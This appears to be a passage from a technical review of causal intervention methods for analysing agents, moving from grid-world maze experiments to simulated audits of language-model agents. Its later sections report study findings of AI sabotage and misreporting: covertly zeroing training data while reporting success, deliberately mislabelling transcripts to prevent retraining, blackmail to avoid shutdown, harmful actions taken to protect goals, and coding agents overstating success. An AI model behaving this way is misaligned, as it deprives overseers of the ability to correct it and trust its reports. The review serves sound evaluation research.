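$$X=f_X(U_X),\quad Y=f_Y(X,U_Y),\quad Z=f_Z(X,Y,U_Z)$$

where the *U* terms stand for chance. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(Y=y)$, replaces the middle equation with $Y=y$ and leaves the others as they were, so *X* no longer has any influence on *Y*. Such a model can answer three kinds of question. In the examples below, *R* is the side where a pill lies, *T* is the side the agent goes to, and both can be left (*l*) or right (*r*).

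| Query | Notation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(T=l\mid R=l)$ | When the pill happens to be on the left, how often does the agent go left? |
| Intervention | $P(T=l\mid \mathrm{do}(R=l))$ | When the analyst puts the pill on the left, how often does the agent go left? |
| Counterfactual | $P(T_{R=r}=l\mid R=l,\,T=l)$ | The pill was on the left and the agent went left. Would it still have gone left with the pill on the right? |

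Delétang and colleagues estimated most of their probabilities from 1,000 simulated episodes, starting from a flat prior, which for two outcomes is equivalent to having already seen each one once. An agent that succeeds in all 250 of 250 episodes therefore gets 251/252, or 0.996. That number appears repeatedly in their results and may often indicate a perfect record. An agent that fails about 1% of the time could still succeed in all 250 episodes, so these experiments can reveal an agent's habits but not failures as rare as the humanoid's falls.

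### The pill and the floor

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a pill at one end of the crossbar. The agent gets a reward for the pill, and reaching either end finishes the episode. The floor of the maze is either sand or grass. Agent A trained only in mazes with sand and the pill on the left, or grass and the pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations.

In agent A's training mazes both agents find the pill at least 98% of the time, so watching them there can't tell an analyst whether they go by the pill or by the floor. A confounder, the choice of maze, determines both. The probability that an analyst estimates by watching is

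$$P(T=l\mid R=l)=\sum_f P(F=f\mid R=l)\,q_f$$

where *F* is the type of floor and $q_f$ is the probability that the agent goes left on floor *f* when the pill is on the left. In these mazes a pill on the left always comes with sand, so sand gets a weight of 1 and grass a weight of 0. To find out what happens when someone places the pill on the left regardless of the floor, the analyst uses the adjustment formula, which weights each floor by how common it is overall:

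$$P(T=l\mid \mathrm{do}(R=l))=\sum_f P(F=f)\,q_f$$

An agent that ignores the pill might go left 99.6% of the time on sand and 1.3% on grass. If the floor is always sand when the pill is on the left, the observed probability of going left in those cases is $1\times0.996+0\times0.013=0.996$. The adjustment formula estimates the probability of going left if we put the pill on the left without changing the floor. If the two floors are equally common, this is $0.5\times0.996+0.5\times0.013$, or about 0.505. For an agent that goes by the pill alone, both probabilities would be 0.996.

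The formula can only reweight recorded cases, and the recordings from agent A's training mazes include no grass maze with the pill on the left. A flat prior would fill that gap with 0.5, and the formula would then return about 0.75 for both agents, from which we could learn nothing about either. So the team had to create the missing mazes. They randomly chose one of the two usual mazes and whether to switch the pill's side, and recorded where the agent ended up. They then did the same with the floor.

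| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill happens to be there | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill happens to be there | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst puts the pill there | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst puts the pill there | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst lays sand | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the analyst lays grass | 0.987 | 0.497 |

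The last two rows differ from the published table, in which the agent goes left on grass and right on sand. The published rows contradict the paper's description of how agent A trained. The released code matches that description. It puts the pill at the north end on sand and the south end on grass, and the agent enters from the west, so north is on its left. The table's floor labels are probably swapped, but the conclusion would be the same either way.

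Agent A's 0.536 and 0.473 look like the scores of an agent that guesses, but it isn't guessing. The effect of the pill on its choice is the difference between two interventions:

$$P(T=l\mid \mathrm{do}(R=l))-P(T=l\mid \mathrm{do}(R=r))=0.536-(1-0.473)=0.009$$

The same calculation for the floor gives 0.983. For agent B, the effect of the pill is 0.992 and the effect of the floor is 0.012. Agent A almost always follows the floor, which happens to lead it to the pill about half the time.

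Training rewarded both agents for the same thing, but they bring about different outcomes outside agent A's training mazes. It is harder to tell whether agent A has an odd goal or a mistaken rule for finding pills, since either would send it to the same place.

The team also report only where the agents went, not their value estimates. The network in the released code outputs a value estimate alongside the action probabilities, and the debugger stores both at every step. If agent A's estimate fell when someone moved the pill to the "wrong" side, but the agent kept walking the way the floor indicated, then its critic would be responding to the pill and its actor to the floor, a mismatch like the one in CoinRun. An analyst could check this using the same interventions, with almost no extra work.

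### A memory kept against a wall

An agent that remembers a signal by walking along one wall of a corridor looks just like one that remembers it internally, until someone moves the agent. In the second experiment, a tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end of the crossbar holds the reward, and the agent sees only the squares next to it. The experiment compared an agent with a recurrent memory layer to one with no internal memory. Both nearly always reached the correct end. The agent with memory did so with probability 0.996, and the one without did so with probability 0.990 or 0.977, depending on the tile.

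After three steps, Delétang and colleagues pushed each agent across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 after one kind of tile and 0.004 after the other. This agent had been using its position to keep track of which tile it had seen, and after the push its position indicated the wrong tile.

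The second agent couldn't have stored the signal internally, so its failure confirms that the test detects what it should. The push is more informative for an agent with a memory layer, which the agent may or may not use. If that agent recovers, it must have retained the signal internally, though it may also use the wall.

A change made partway through an episode can destroy information that the agent needs, and its behaviour afterwards is then weak evidence of which outcome it pursues. Someone who saw only the episodes with a push might wrongly conclude that the agent without memory prefers the end with no reward.

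### Moving the reward around a room

The third experiment tested whether an agent can collect a pill anywhere in a square room. Agent A trained with pills all over the room, and agent B only with pills in the southern quadrant. When the test pill was in the south, agent A succeeded with probability 0.988 and agent B with probability 0.965. When the team moved the pill, agent A did almost as well, with 0.985 in the north and 0.987 in the east, but agent B fell to 0.230 in the north and 0.507 in the east.

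The team note that agent B did worse the further the pill was from the south, and suggest that it had generalised to some degree. It may instead have reached the pill by accident, since an agent that heads south by habit will cross some pills on the way, just as a CoinRun agent heading right runs into coins. Measuring how often agent B crosses a given square when the pill is elsewhere would show how much of the 0.507 is accidental.

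The released code gives another reason to check, because in its only restricted version of this room, the agent always starts near the corner opposite the pill. If agent B trained on that version, it could have succeeded by crossing the room in one direction without looking for anything.

### What one choice reveals about a preference

In the fourth experiment there are two rooms, each with a red and a green pill, and a door blocks one of the rooms. An analyst watches an unknown agent enter the open room and take the red pill, and wants to know whether it would also have taken red if the other room had been open. With a simulator the analyst could rewind and open the other room, but with only a recording the analyst has to infer the answer from knowledge of similar agents.

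Delétang and colleagues therefore trained reference agents, some with a reward for red pills and others with a reward for green, and used their behaviour to estimate how likely each type is to take each pill. Suppose both types take their favourite colour 99% of the time and are equally common. After one red choice, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the unknown agent is the red type at 0.99. The probability that it would have taken red in the other room is

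$$0.99\times0.99+0.01\times0.01\approx0.98$$

That is a lot of confidence to draw from a single action, and nearly all of it comes from assuming that the agent must be one of the two types. In the released version of the level, the red pill is always in the top row of the room and the green one below it. An agent that always went for the upper pill would take red every time without responding to colour. Add this third type, with the same prior probability as the others, and the probability that the agent prefers red drops from 0.99 to about 0.5:

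$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.01+1}=0.495$$

The prediction for the other room barely changes, because the upper pill is red there too. So the model can predict the agent correctly in both rooms even if the analyst is quite wrong about its preference. Swapping the two pills would show whether the agent chooses by colour or position, but only an analyst who had thought of position would try it. The unknown agent may also have trained differently from all the reference agents, in which case the analyst is comparing it with the wrong population.

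### Who follows whom

Behaviour that looks like a preference can also come from another agent. The fifth experiment has a red and a blue agent that move left or right, and one of them tends to copy the other. Two models fit the recordings equally well:

$$P(B,R)=P(B)\,P(R\mid B)=P(R)\,P(B\mid R)$$

*B* and *R* now denote the moves of the blue and red agents. The probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 however many episodes the analyst watches.

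The team broke this tie by forcing the red agent to the left. If blue leads, its own move should be unaffected, with an even chance of going left. If red leads, blue should usually follow, and the published results imply that it does so about 89% of the time. When blue went left, the probability that blue leads became

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.89}\approx0.36$$

When blue went right, the probability that it leads rose to 82%. Going against a push is stronger evidence of leading than going along with one is of following, because a leader goes along with a push half the time by chance. Under the same model, blue would have to follow five independent pushes in a row to bring the probability down to about 5%.

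### Fetching a key that may not be needed

The last experiment places a reward behind a door that is open or closed at random, with a key somewhere in the room. Agent A trained with both kinds of door and agent B only with closed ones. Agent A gets the reward with probability 0.977 and agent B with probability 0.991. The team wanted to know whether the door affects the reward by changing whether the agent fetches the key.

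When the researchers closed the door, both agents took the key with probability 0.998. When they opened it, agent A took the key with probability 0.513 and agent B with 0.996. Only agent A therefore responds to the door, although it still picks up an unnecessary key about half the time.

Watching agent A gives a misleading picture of what the key does. Its success rate is 0.974 when it takes the key and 0.989 when it doesn't, as if the key made no difference. But it only skips the key when the door is open. When the team controlled whether the agent had the key, its success rate was 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it. They then combined the two steps, with *D* for the door, *K* for taking the key and $R=1$ for getting the reward:

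$$f(D)=\sum_k P(R=1\mid \mathrm{do}(K=k))\,P(K=k\mid \mathrm{do}(D))$$

For agent A this gives $0.979\times0.998+0.497\times0.002\approx0.978$ with a closed door and $0.979\times0.513+0.497\times0.487\approx0.744$ with an open one, a difference of 0.234. For agent B the difference is 0.001.

Agent A's success rate with an open door is 0.995, not 0.744. The formula gives the lower figure because it uses an average penalty for lacking the key, taken over open and closed doors, but an agent without a key fails only at closed doors. Skipping the key loses no rewards when the door is open. If the agent skipped it just as often when the door was closed, it would lose nearly half its rewards. The 0.234 is roughly the average of these two losses. The simpler comparison, 0.998 against 0.513, already shows that the door influences whether agent A fetches the key.

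Agent B's success rate without the key, 0.334, may also rest on very little data, because agent B almost never skips the key. If it did so just once with an open door and then succeeded, a flat prior would turn that single episode into a success rate of 2/3 for open doors. Averaging this with a rate near zero for closed doors gives almost exactly 0.334. So although agent A's rate is much higher, at 0.497, the gap may not mean that agent B gets confused at an open door when it has no key. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that they report sample sizes without confidence intervals, and recommend adding them.

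### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Controlled changes can also test explanations based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps sometimes highlight the area around the tunnel, from which researchers might infer that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers on reinforcement learning. Only three came with any additional or more direct experimental evidence.

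Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim based on a saliency map in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what it does as a result. They then test the claim in Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which the analyst can edit the game state. Most saliency methods blur, mask or recolour pixels, which can produce frames that the game could never draw. Editing the game state and letting the program draw the frame avoids this, but the edit may still change more than one thing. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it also alters something else that matters. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from everything else on the screen.

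For Breakout, they shifted the bricks sideways. If the map reflected a general interest in tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still wasn't symmetrical. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the map is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

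They also say that the hypothesis about aiming fails for some tunnels. That doesn't follow, because they measured the saliency maps and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim equally well at tunnels on both sides even if its saliency maps differed between them. They could test the claim about behaviour by counting how often the ball enters a tunnel on each side and comparing this with a wall that has no tunnel.

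Their second example, which does measure behaviour, uses Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, which could work because the game is deterministic. The team changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it at intervals with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned different amounts of reward in each case, usually because it died earlier, and did worst when the numbers were out of order. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were only 0.041 to 0.274.

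So the agent's play depends on the score display, but we can't tell from how strongly the map highlights the display how changing it will affect the agent. This is also a clear case of an agent using something connected with its reward without pursuing it. The number on the screen isn't the reward, and changing it made the agent play worse rather than chase larger numbers.

In the third example, Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player. They saw no substantial relationship in 1,000 recorded frames, but the results differed among the five enemies. One became more salient as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency, which is far too strong to be chance. Another became slightly less salient. When the team moved the enemies themselves, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was distinguishable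 from zero. Distance therefore probably didn't cause the first enemy's higher saliency when it was near.

### Measuring intention

When an autonomous car hits someone, investigators have one recording and want to know whether the car's policy was bringing about the collision or failing to prevent it. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes a retrospective analysis based on two measures, agency and the intention quotient, and generates counterfactual scenarios to supplement the recording.

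One way to express the idea uses three probabilities of the outcome from a given state. Let $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, and $p_\pi$ the probability under the agent's own policy. Then

$$\text{agency}=p_{\max}-p_{\min},\qquad \text{intention quotient}=\frac{p_\pi-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could have affected the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent made the outcome as likely as it could, and 0 if the agent made the outcome as unlikely as it could.

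Suppose that on a dry road the probability of a collision could range from 0.05 to 0.85, depending on how the car drives, and is 0.25 under its actual policy. The car's agency is then 0.8 and its quotient is 0.25. On ice, the range might be only 0.80 to 0.85. A policy with a collision probability of 0.84 would have a high quotient, 0.8, but with an agency of 0.05 the car could hardly have made a collision less likely. The analyst can therefore run a counterfactual scenario in which the car has more control, such as one with a dry road or an earlier sighting of the pedestrian, and check whether its behaviour still favours the collision.

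The quotient addresses the problem of mistaking a lack of opportunity for a preference, which also affects searches for low-reward levels. But it can't distinguish an outcome the agent pursues from a side effect. A car that values only speed may behave almost exactly like one that wants to hit pedestrians who are in its way. It would have a high quotient for both outcomes, so the analyst would need scenarios in which driving fast and hitting someone require different actions. The calculation also requires a model good enough to work out the best and worst possible policies. Finally, a clumsy agent can have a low quotient for an outcome it is trying to achieve.

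Interventions can also test whether a system is an agent at all. Google DeepMind (2022) described agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions begin to affect the world differently, and outlined experiments to test for this. In the T-maze, an analyst could reverse the controls so that "left" moves the agent right. An agent that pursues the pill should adjust. However, an agent with fixed parameters can adjust only if it can detect the reversal and training has prepared it to respond. Otherwise, the analyst may need to retrain it with reversed controls, which would test the training process as well as the finished agent.

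### Variables nobody thought of, and worlds the agent never met

An experiment can test only the variables that researchers choose to change. Delétang and colleagues could easily see that the floor was correlated with the pill. If they had moved only the pill, they would have learned that agent A doesn't follow it, but not what the agent follows instead. They say the main difficulty is finding the right hypotheses and experiments, which can take a great deal of work. They expect the method to apply to language models, where choosing what to change may be even harder.

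Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since twenty variables with two settings each have over a million combinations. Changing them one at a time takes only twenty comparisons but misses cases such as the car that brakes for either a red light or a pedestrian. Generative search can help because it may produce a scene with a feature the analyst hadn't considered, which a controlled experiment can then test. Atrey and colleagues similarly see saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test.

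The other difficulty is that the altered environment may be new to the agent. In Amidar, the agent had never seen scores change at random. Its rewards may have fallen because it relied on the score to track its place in the game, or because the unfamiliar input disrupted its network in some other way. If an agent has a memory, what it remembers may also no longer match the altered environment. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions wouldn't work well on such agents. Restoring the agent's saved memory before each new branch stops the changes from accumulating, but it doesn't remove this mismatch.

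Agent A had never seen sand with the pill on the right either, so the experiment shows how it generalises rather than what it learned to do in such a maze. It went to the end that matched the floor nearly every time, which suggests it was following a rule rather than confused. An analyst could test this further with a third kind of floor that had never been paired with either side. If agent A then went to the pill wherever it lay, the pill would matter to it after all, but only when the floor didn't indicate a side. If it wandered or always went the same way, the analyst would have to work out whether it was indifferent to the pill or the new floor had confused it.

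## Generated environments for language-model agents and robots

The pill experiments took place in grid worlds, which are small programs. An AI agent that handles a company's email instead works with colleagues' messages, shared files and the output of other software, and someone has to write all of this before a test can start. Researchers can now leave most of the writing to a second language model, which simulates everyone and everything the agent deals with.

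### A language model as the environment

*Petri* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an open-source tool that works this way. A researcher first writes a *seed instruction*, which outlines a scenario in a few sentences. In one published example, the agent advises a wealth management firm and can read a file showing that, from the next day, new instructions will make it favour high-risk investments for every client. The scenario tests whether the agent tries to preserve its current goal.

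An *auditor* model turns the seed into a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), messages from users and a set of tools, such as a command line. When the agent uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. If the agent refuses a request, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A *judge* model scores the whole transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts, revises the seed and runs it again. The agent's parameters stay fixed. Anthropic recommends keeping a person in the loop because the models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

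This search runs over text, without a latent vector or gradients. The judge's score is the target function, since a language model in ordinary use doesn't output a value estimate. A general language model can write a scene that the agent has never encountered, unlike the Atari generators, which learned from the agent's own play. But the model hasn't learned from recordings of the particular office it is imitating, so the scene may be wrong in ways that matter to the agent.

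For the first release, Anthropic ran 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model tested. The runs produced deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic warns that the average scores mean little in absolute terms, because many of the seeds don't try to elicit the behaviour being scored. If only 5 of the 111 seeds gave an agent a reason to resist shutdown, an agent that resisted whenever it had a reason would do so in less than 5% of its runs.

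Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring a single behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool works out what to look for, writes many scenarios, plays them and scores each run from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score at least 7:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge 7]$$

They measured this rate in 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as a neutral judge. Each measurement used three sets of 100 runs.

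To check the tool, they instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. The rates differed clearly for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's scores on the same 40 transcripts. So the tool can detect strong, deliberate behaviour, which is easier than detecting behaviour that an agent shows only occasionally.

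The rate also depends on the maximum number of turns, because the tool continues each conversation until it elicits the behaviour or reaches that limit. An agent with a 5% chance of showing the behaviour on each turn would show it in 5% of conversations with a one-turn limit and about 54% of those with a fifteen-turn limit. More turns can also lower the rate. Agents favoured themselves less in longer conversations, where they had a chance to take back a biased first answer.

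### Searching for prompts that people might write

An auditor that follows a seed still depends on a person's ideas. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model to do the searching. The researcher specifies a behaviour, such as a harmful response or a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), and the *investigator* model writes prompts that should elicit it from a fixed target model. Li and colleagues train the investigator to imitate a posterior distribution over prompts. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

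$$p(x\mid y)\propto p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the target model shows the behaviour when given the prompt. The second is the prior probability of the prompt, which plays the same role as the generator in a search over images. Suppose a string of gibberish elicits the behaviour 90% of the time and a plain question elicits it 3% of the time, but the question is a billion times more likely to occur as text. The posterior then favours the question by a factor of about 33 million. Once trained, the investigator can propose prompts for many behaviours without a new search for each.

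A search for rare cases can also say something about frequency, provided the analyst keeps track of how unusual the cases are. A profile on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown describes work on this by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce trains agents by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour, and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show it. A general bound of this kind is

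$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log f(x)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the behaviour on prompt *x*, *p* is the distribution of ordinary prompts, and *q* is the distribution of prompts from the search. The last term measures how far *q* is from *p*. Suppose the search finds a group of prompts that makes up one in a thousand ordinary prompts, and the behaviour occurs half the time on each of them. The bound then guarantees an overall rate of at least 0.05%. The true rate may be much higher, because the search may have missed other groups. The guarantee also depends on how well *p* matches the prompts users type. If *p* is a language model's approximation of ordinary text, it may differ from them a good deal.

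### Changing one part of the scenario

When an agent does something alarming, any of the thousands of words in the transcript may have contributed. To find the cause, researchers can vary parts of the scenario separately, as in the grid-world experiments.

While testing Petri, Anthropic noticed agents reporting their fictional employers to outside authorities. The team identified four possible causes from one model's transcripts: how independently the agent was supposed to act, whether the company's leaders were involved, dramatic hints that officials must not find out, and whether there was any wrongdoing. They tested each across several models. Independence, the leaders' involvement and the presence of wrongdoing had substantial effects. The dramatic hints had a measurable effect on only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

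In one scenario without wrongdoing, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents stated that this was safe, but staff also wrote about keeping it "under wraps". Some agents still tried to report the company, though less often. Anthropic takes this as evidence that agents respond partly to the shape of a story. However, an agent might also reasonably doubt a company that calls its dumping harmless but wants to hide it. A version without the secrecy would help separate these explanations.

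These experiments make what Atrey and colleagues called "fat-hand" interventions, because the auditor writes new text for every run. When a seed makes the leaders complicit, the auditor may also write more threatening emails, and repeating the run won't average out this difference. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't guarantee that exactly one word changes between cases.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the documents fixed. They asked models to label whether an AI agent had followed its operator's instructions in each of 18 transcripts. The agent had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Some of the agents had refused to help with experiments meant to cause distress in AI models, and others to maintain a political surveillance system. The team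 varied one sentence, which stated what would happen to the labelled transcripts. In the standard version, developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed version, they would do this with "compliant" ones.

The results for Claude Mythos Preview, with 90 calls per condition, were:

| Condition | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| Standard consequence | 85.6% |
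| No consequence stated | 27.8% |
| Reversed consequence | 16.7% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of "non-compliant" | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one. The difference comes from the stated consequence, the only thing that changed between the two versions, and not from a lack of skill, since these models could clearly label the transcripts correctly. The 90 calls covered only 18 transcripts, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be if each call had used a different transcript.

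The stricter definition reduced wrong labels partly because Mythos Preview did not answer in the required form in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. When Lynch and colleagues offered an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. This is fairly good evidence of a preference about the consequence, since by declining the model could have avoided both giving a false label and contributing to training it objected to.

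It is harder to say what the preference is for. The models may be protecting ethical refusals, as some of their written reasoning suggests, or avoiding whichever label would get another model retrained. Either would produce the difference between the standard and reversed versions. Transcripts in which an agent refused something trivial, such as changing a font, could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that protects ethical refusals should label those transcripts correctly even when the label has consequences. Models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1.1% to 14.4% of standard calls, so the wording alone doesn't force the error. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about topics that Claude models tend to care about, and other models might mislabel transcripts about other topics.

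Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied two factors over a much wider range. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to produce 252 conflicts in which the model had to do the harm or lose the goal. They first asked the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and turned its answers into two scales. They then predicted its choice in each conflict from a simple sum:

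$$D_{ij}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G_i-\beta_H H_j$$

$D_{ij}$ is the log-odds of choosing harm *j* to protect goal *i*, $G_i$ is the goal's importance, and $H_j$ is the harm's severity. The sum explained 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. A more important goal therefore makes the model more willing to do each harm by roughly the same amount. This fits an agent that weighs goals against harms better than one that follows a fixed list of forbidden acts. But the researchers assigned the goals in the prompt, so the weights measure how much the model will do for a goal it has been given, which may differ from what it pursues without an assigned goal.

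### From a single case to a rate

One transcript from a generated scenario can show that a behaviour is possible. Lynch and colleagues describe a fictional AI project that was about to train away a model's ability to withdraw its consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the project's research agent, had objected and been overruled. It secretly replaced the training data with zeros, so the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing, and reported that the run had gone well.

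Over 20 runs of this scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times, 11 of them covertly. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and only once. The rate of 11 in 20 applies to this scenario, which the team had repeatedly revised while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model may have had zero covert cases because nobody looked for a version of the scenario in which it would interfere covertly. Even within this scenario, 20 runs without covert interference are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

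Rates in actual use can be far lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts severe cases in records of real programming sessions. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions in one collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions in another. These rates differ by a factor of about eighteen, so a rate for coding agents means little without a description of the users and tasks.

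A low rate is also open to more than one reading. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of their conflicts into a simulated mailbox and varied how much the agent had to work out for itself:

| What the agent has to work out | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since the prompt states that only the harmful action will save the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action will save the goal | 25.4% |
| Which action will save the goal, after finding the relevant messages | 2.8% |

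The last figure could pass for good behaviour. They split it into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{resolved})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{resolved})$$

A run counts as resolved if the agent either does the harm or refuses to. In the hardest version, 84% of runs ended without either. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. In most runs the agent never got as far as the choice, so a more capable agent with the same inclinations could do much more harm. The difficulty of telling competence from preference, discussed earlier, makes an agent look safer here than it is.

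The form of the answer also mattered. The agent chose harm 47.8% of the time when it read the whole situation at once and described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to act through a software tool. Anyone describing this agent's values would have to explain why it seems to value its goal more when the same choice comes as a tool call.

Gemini's reason for the sabotage is similarly unclear. It may have been protecting the fictional model's ability to withdraw consent. But the scenario also gave Gemini a history of objecting, described it as the team's unofficial technical lead, and had a manager restrict what it could post, so it could have been continuing that character's story or resisting being overruled. Researchers could remove the history, or have the character lose an argument about something unimportant, and see whether the sabotage continues. Until then,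 the 11 covert runs are better evidence of what Gemini does in this story than of which outcome it is trying to bring about.

### When the agent suspects a test

Unlike an Atari agent, a language model can suspect that it is being tested, and some models write this in their reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training. The clues are often simple. For example, Anthropic found Petri transcripts with messages dated 2024, which a model trained on later material could recognise as too old to come from a live conversation.

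An agent's suspicion that its environment is simulated can distort a test's result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) uses Petri simulations to study an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In a majority of their runs, most of the models tested considered whether internet services were simulated. An agent that thinks it is attacking a simulated server may be less careful than it would be with a real one, so the test would overestimate the danger. If it realises that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would underestimate the danger.

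Researchers usually measure an agent's suspicion that it is being tested by searching its output for signs of it. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what in an environment leads language models to unsanctioned behaviour, used GPT-5 to sort a random sample of transcripts by whether the agent showed any suspicion. This method misses agents that suspect a test but don't mention it. Comparing runs with and without such remarks also doesn't establish how suspicion affects behaviour, because an especially contrived run could cause both the suspicion and the misbehaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to interpret.

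Stronger evidence comes from changing how much the agent suspects it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of test awareness. In an older scenario where the agent could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So a rate of zero in a test doesn't prove that the agent would never use blackmail.

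Developers have mostly responded by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. It also rewrote the seeds with more background detail. Together, the two changes reduced voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. Some clues have to stay because they are part of what is being tested, such as unusual authority in a seed that tests what an agent does with it.

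For most models, misbehaviour stayed at about the same level after these changes. Several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, though not necessarily because they were better behaved. A change meant to reduce suspicion had also made the task harder by placing the opportunities to misbehave later and among more routine material, and Anthropic found from the transcripts that some agents had missed them.

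Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. The "win rate", which reflects how often a simulated transcript passes for the real one, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. How often agents cheated on their programming tasks didn't change significantly, which suggests that the earlier cheating wasn't mainly a response to an obviously artificial setting. Anthropic has since released an add-on called Dish, which runs the agent with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it, and has handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

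### When the generator expects a certain story

The tendencies of the model that writes the environment can affect how the agent behaves. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions. In tests about reporting wrongdoing, the agent was supposed to decide for itself whether to contact anyone, but the auditor would ask whether there were authorities who should know. The agent's answer then showed how it responded to a hint rather than what it would do unprompted. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to reduce this, but describes the balance as still imperfect.

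Some habits are harder to notice in a single transcript. The auditor's imitation users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people do, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Gupta and colleagues found larger effects when they changed which model did the writing. For a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral, so an agent could seem biased or balanced depending on which model wrote its questions. In another test, they instructed an agent to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. Its score rose by about 6 points out of 10 over an ordinary agent's when one model played the user, but by only about 1 when GPT-5 did.

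The judge can also add bias. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower misalignment scores than other judges did. To address this, Anthropic averaged over five auditors and five judges in the first Petri study. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's biases but doesn't remove biases that all the models share, and they were all trained on similar text.

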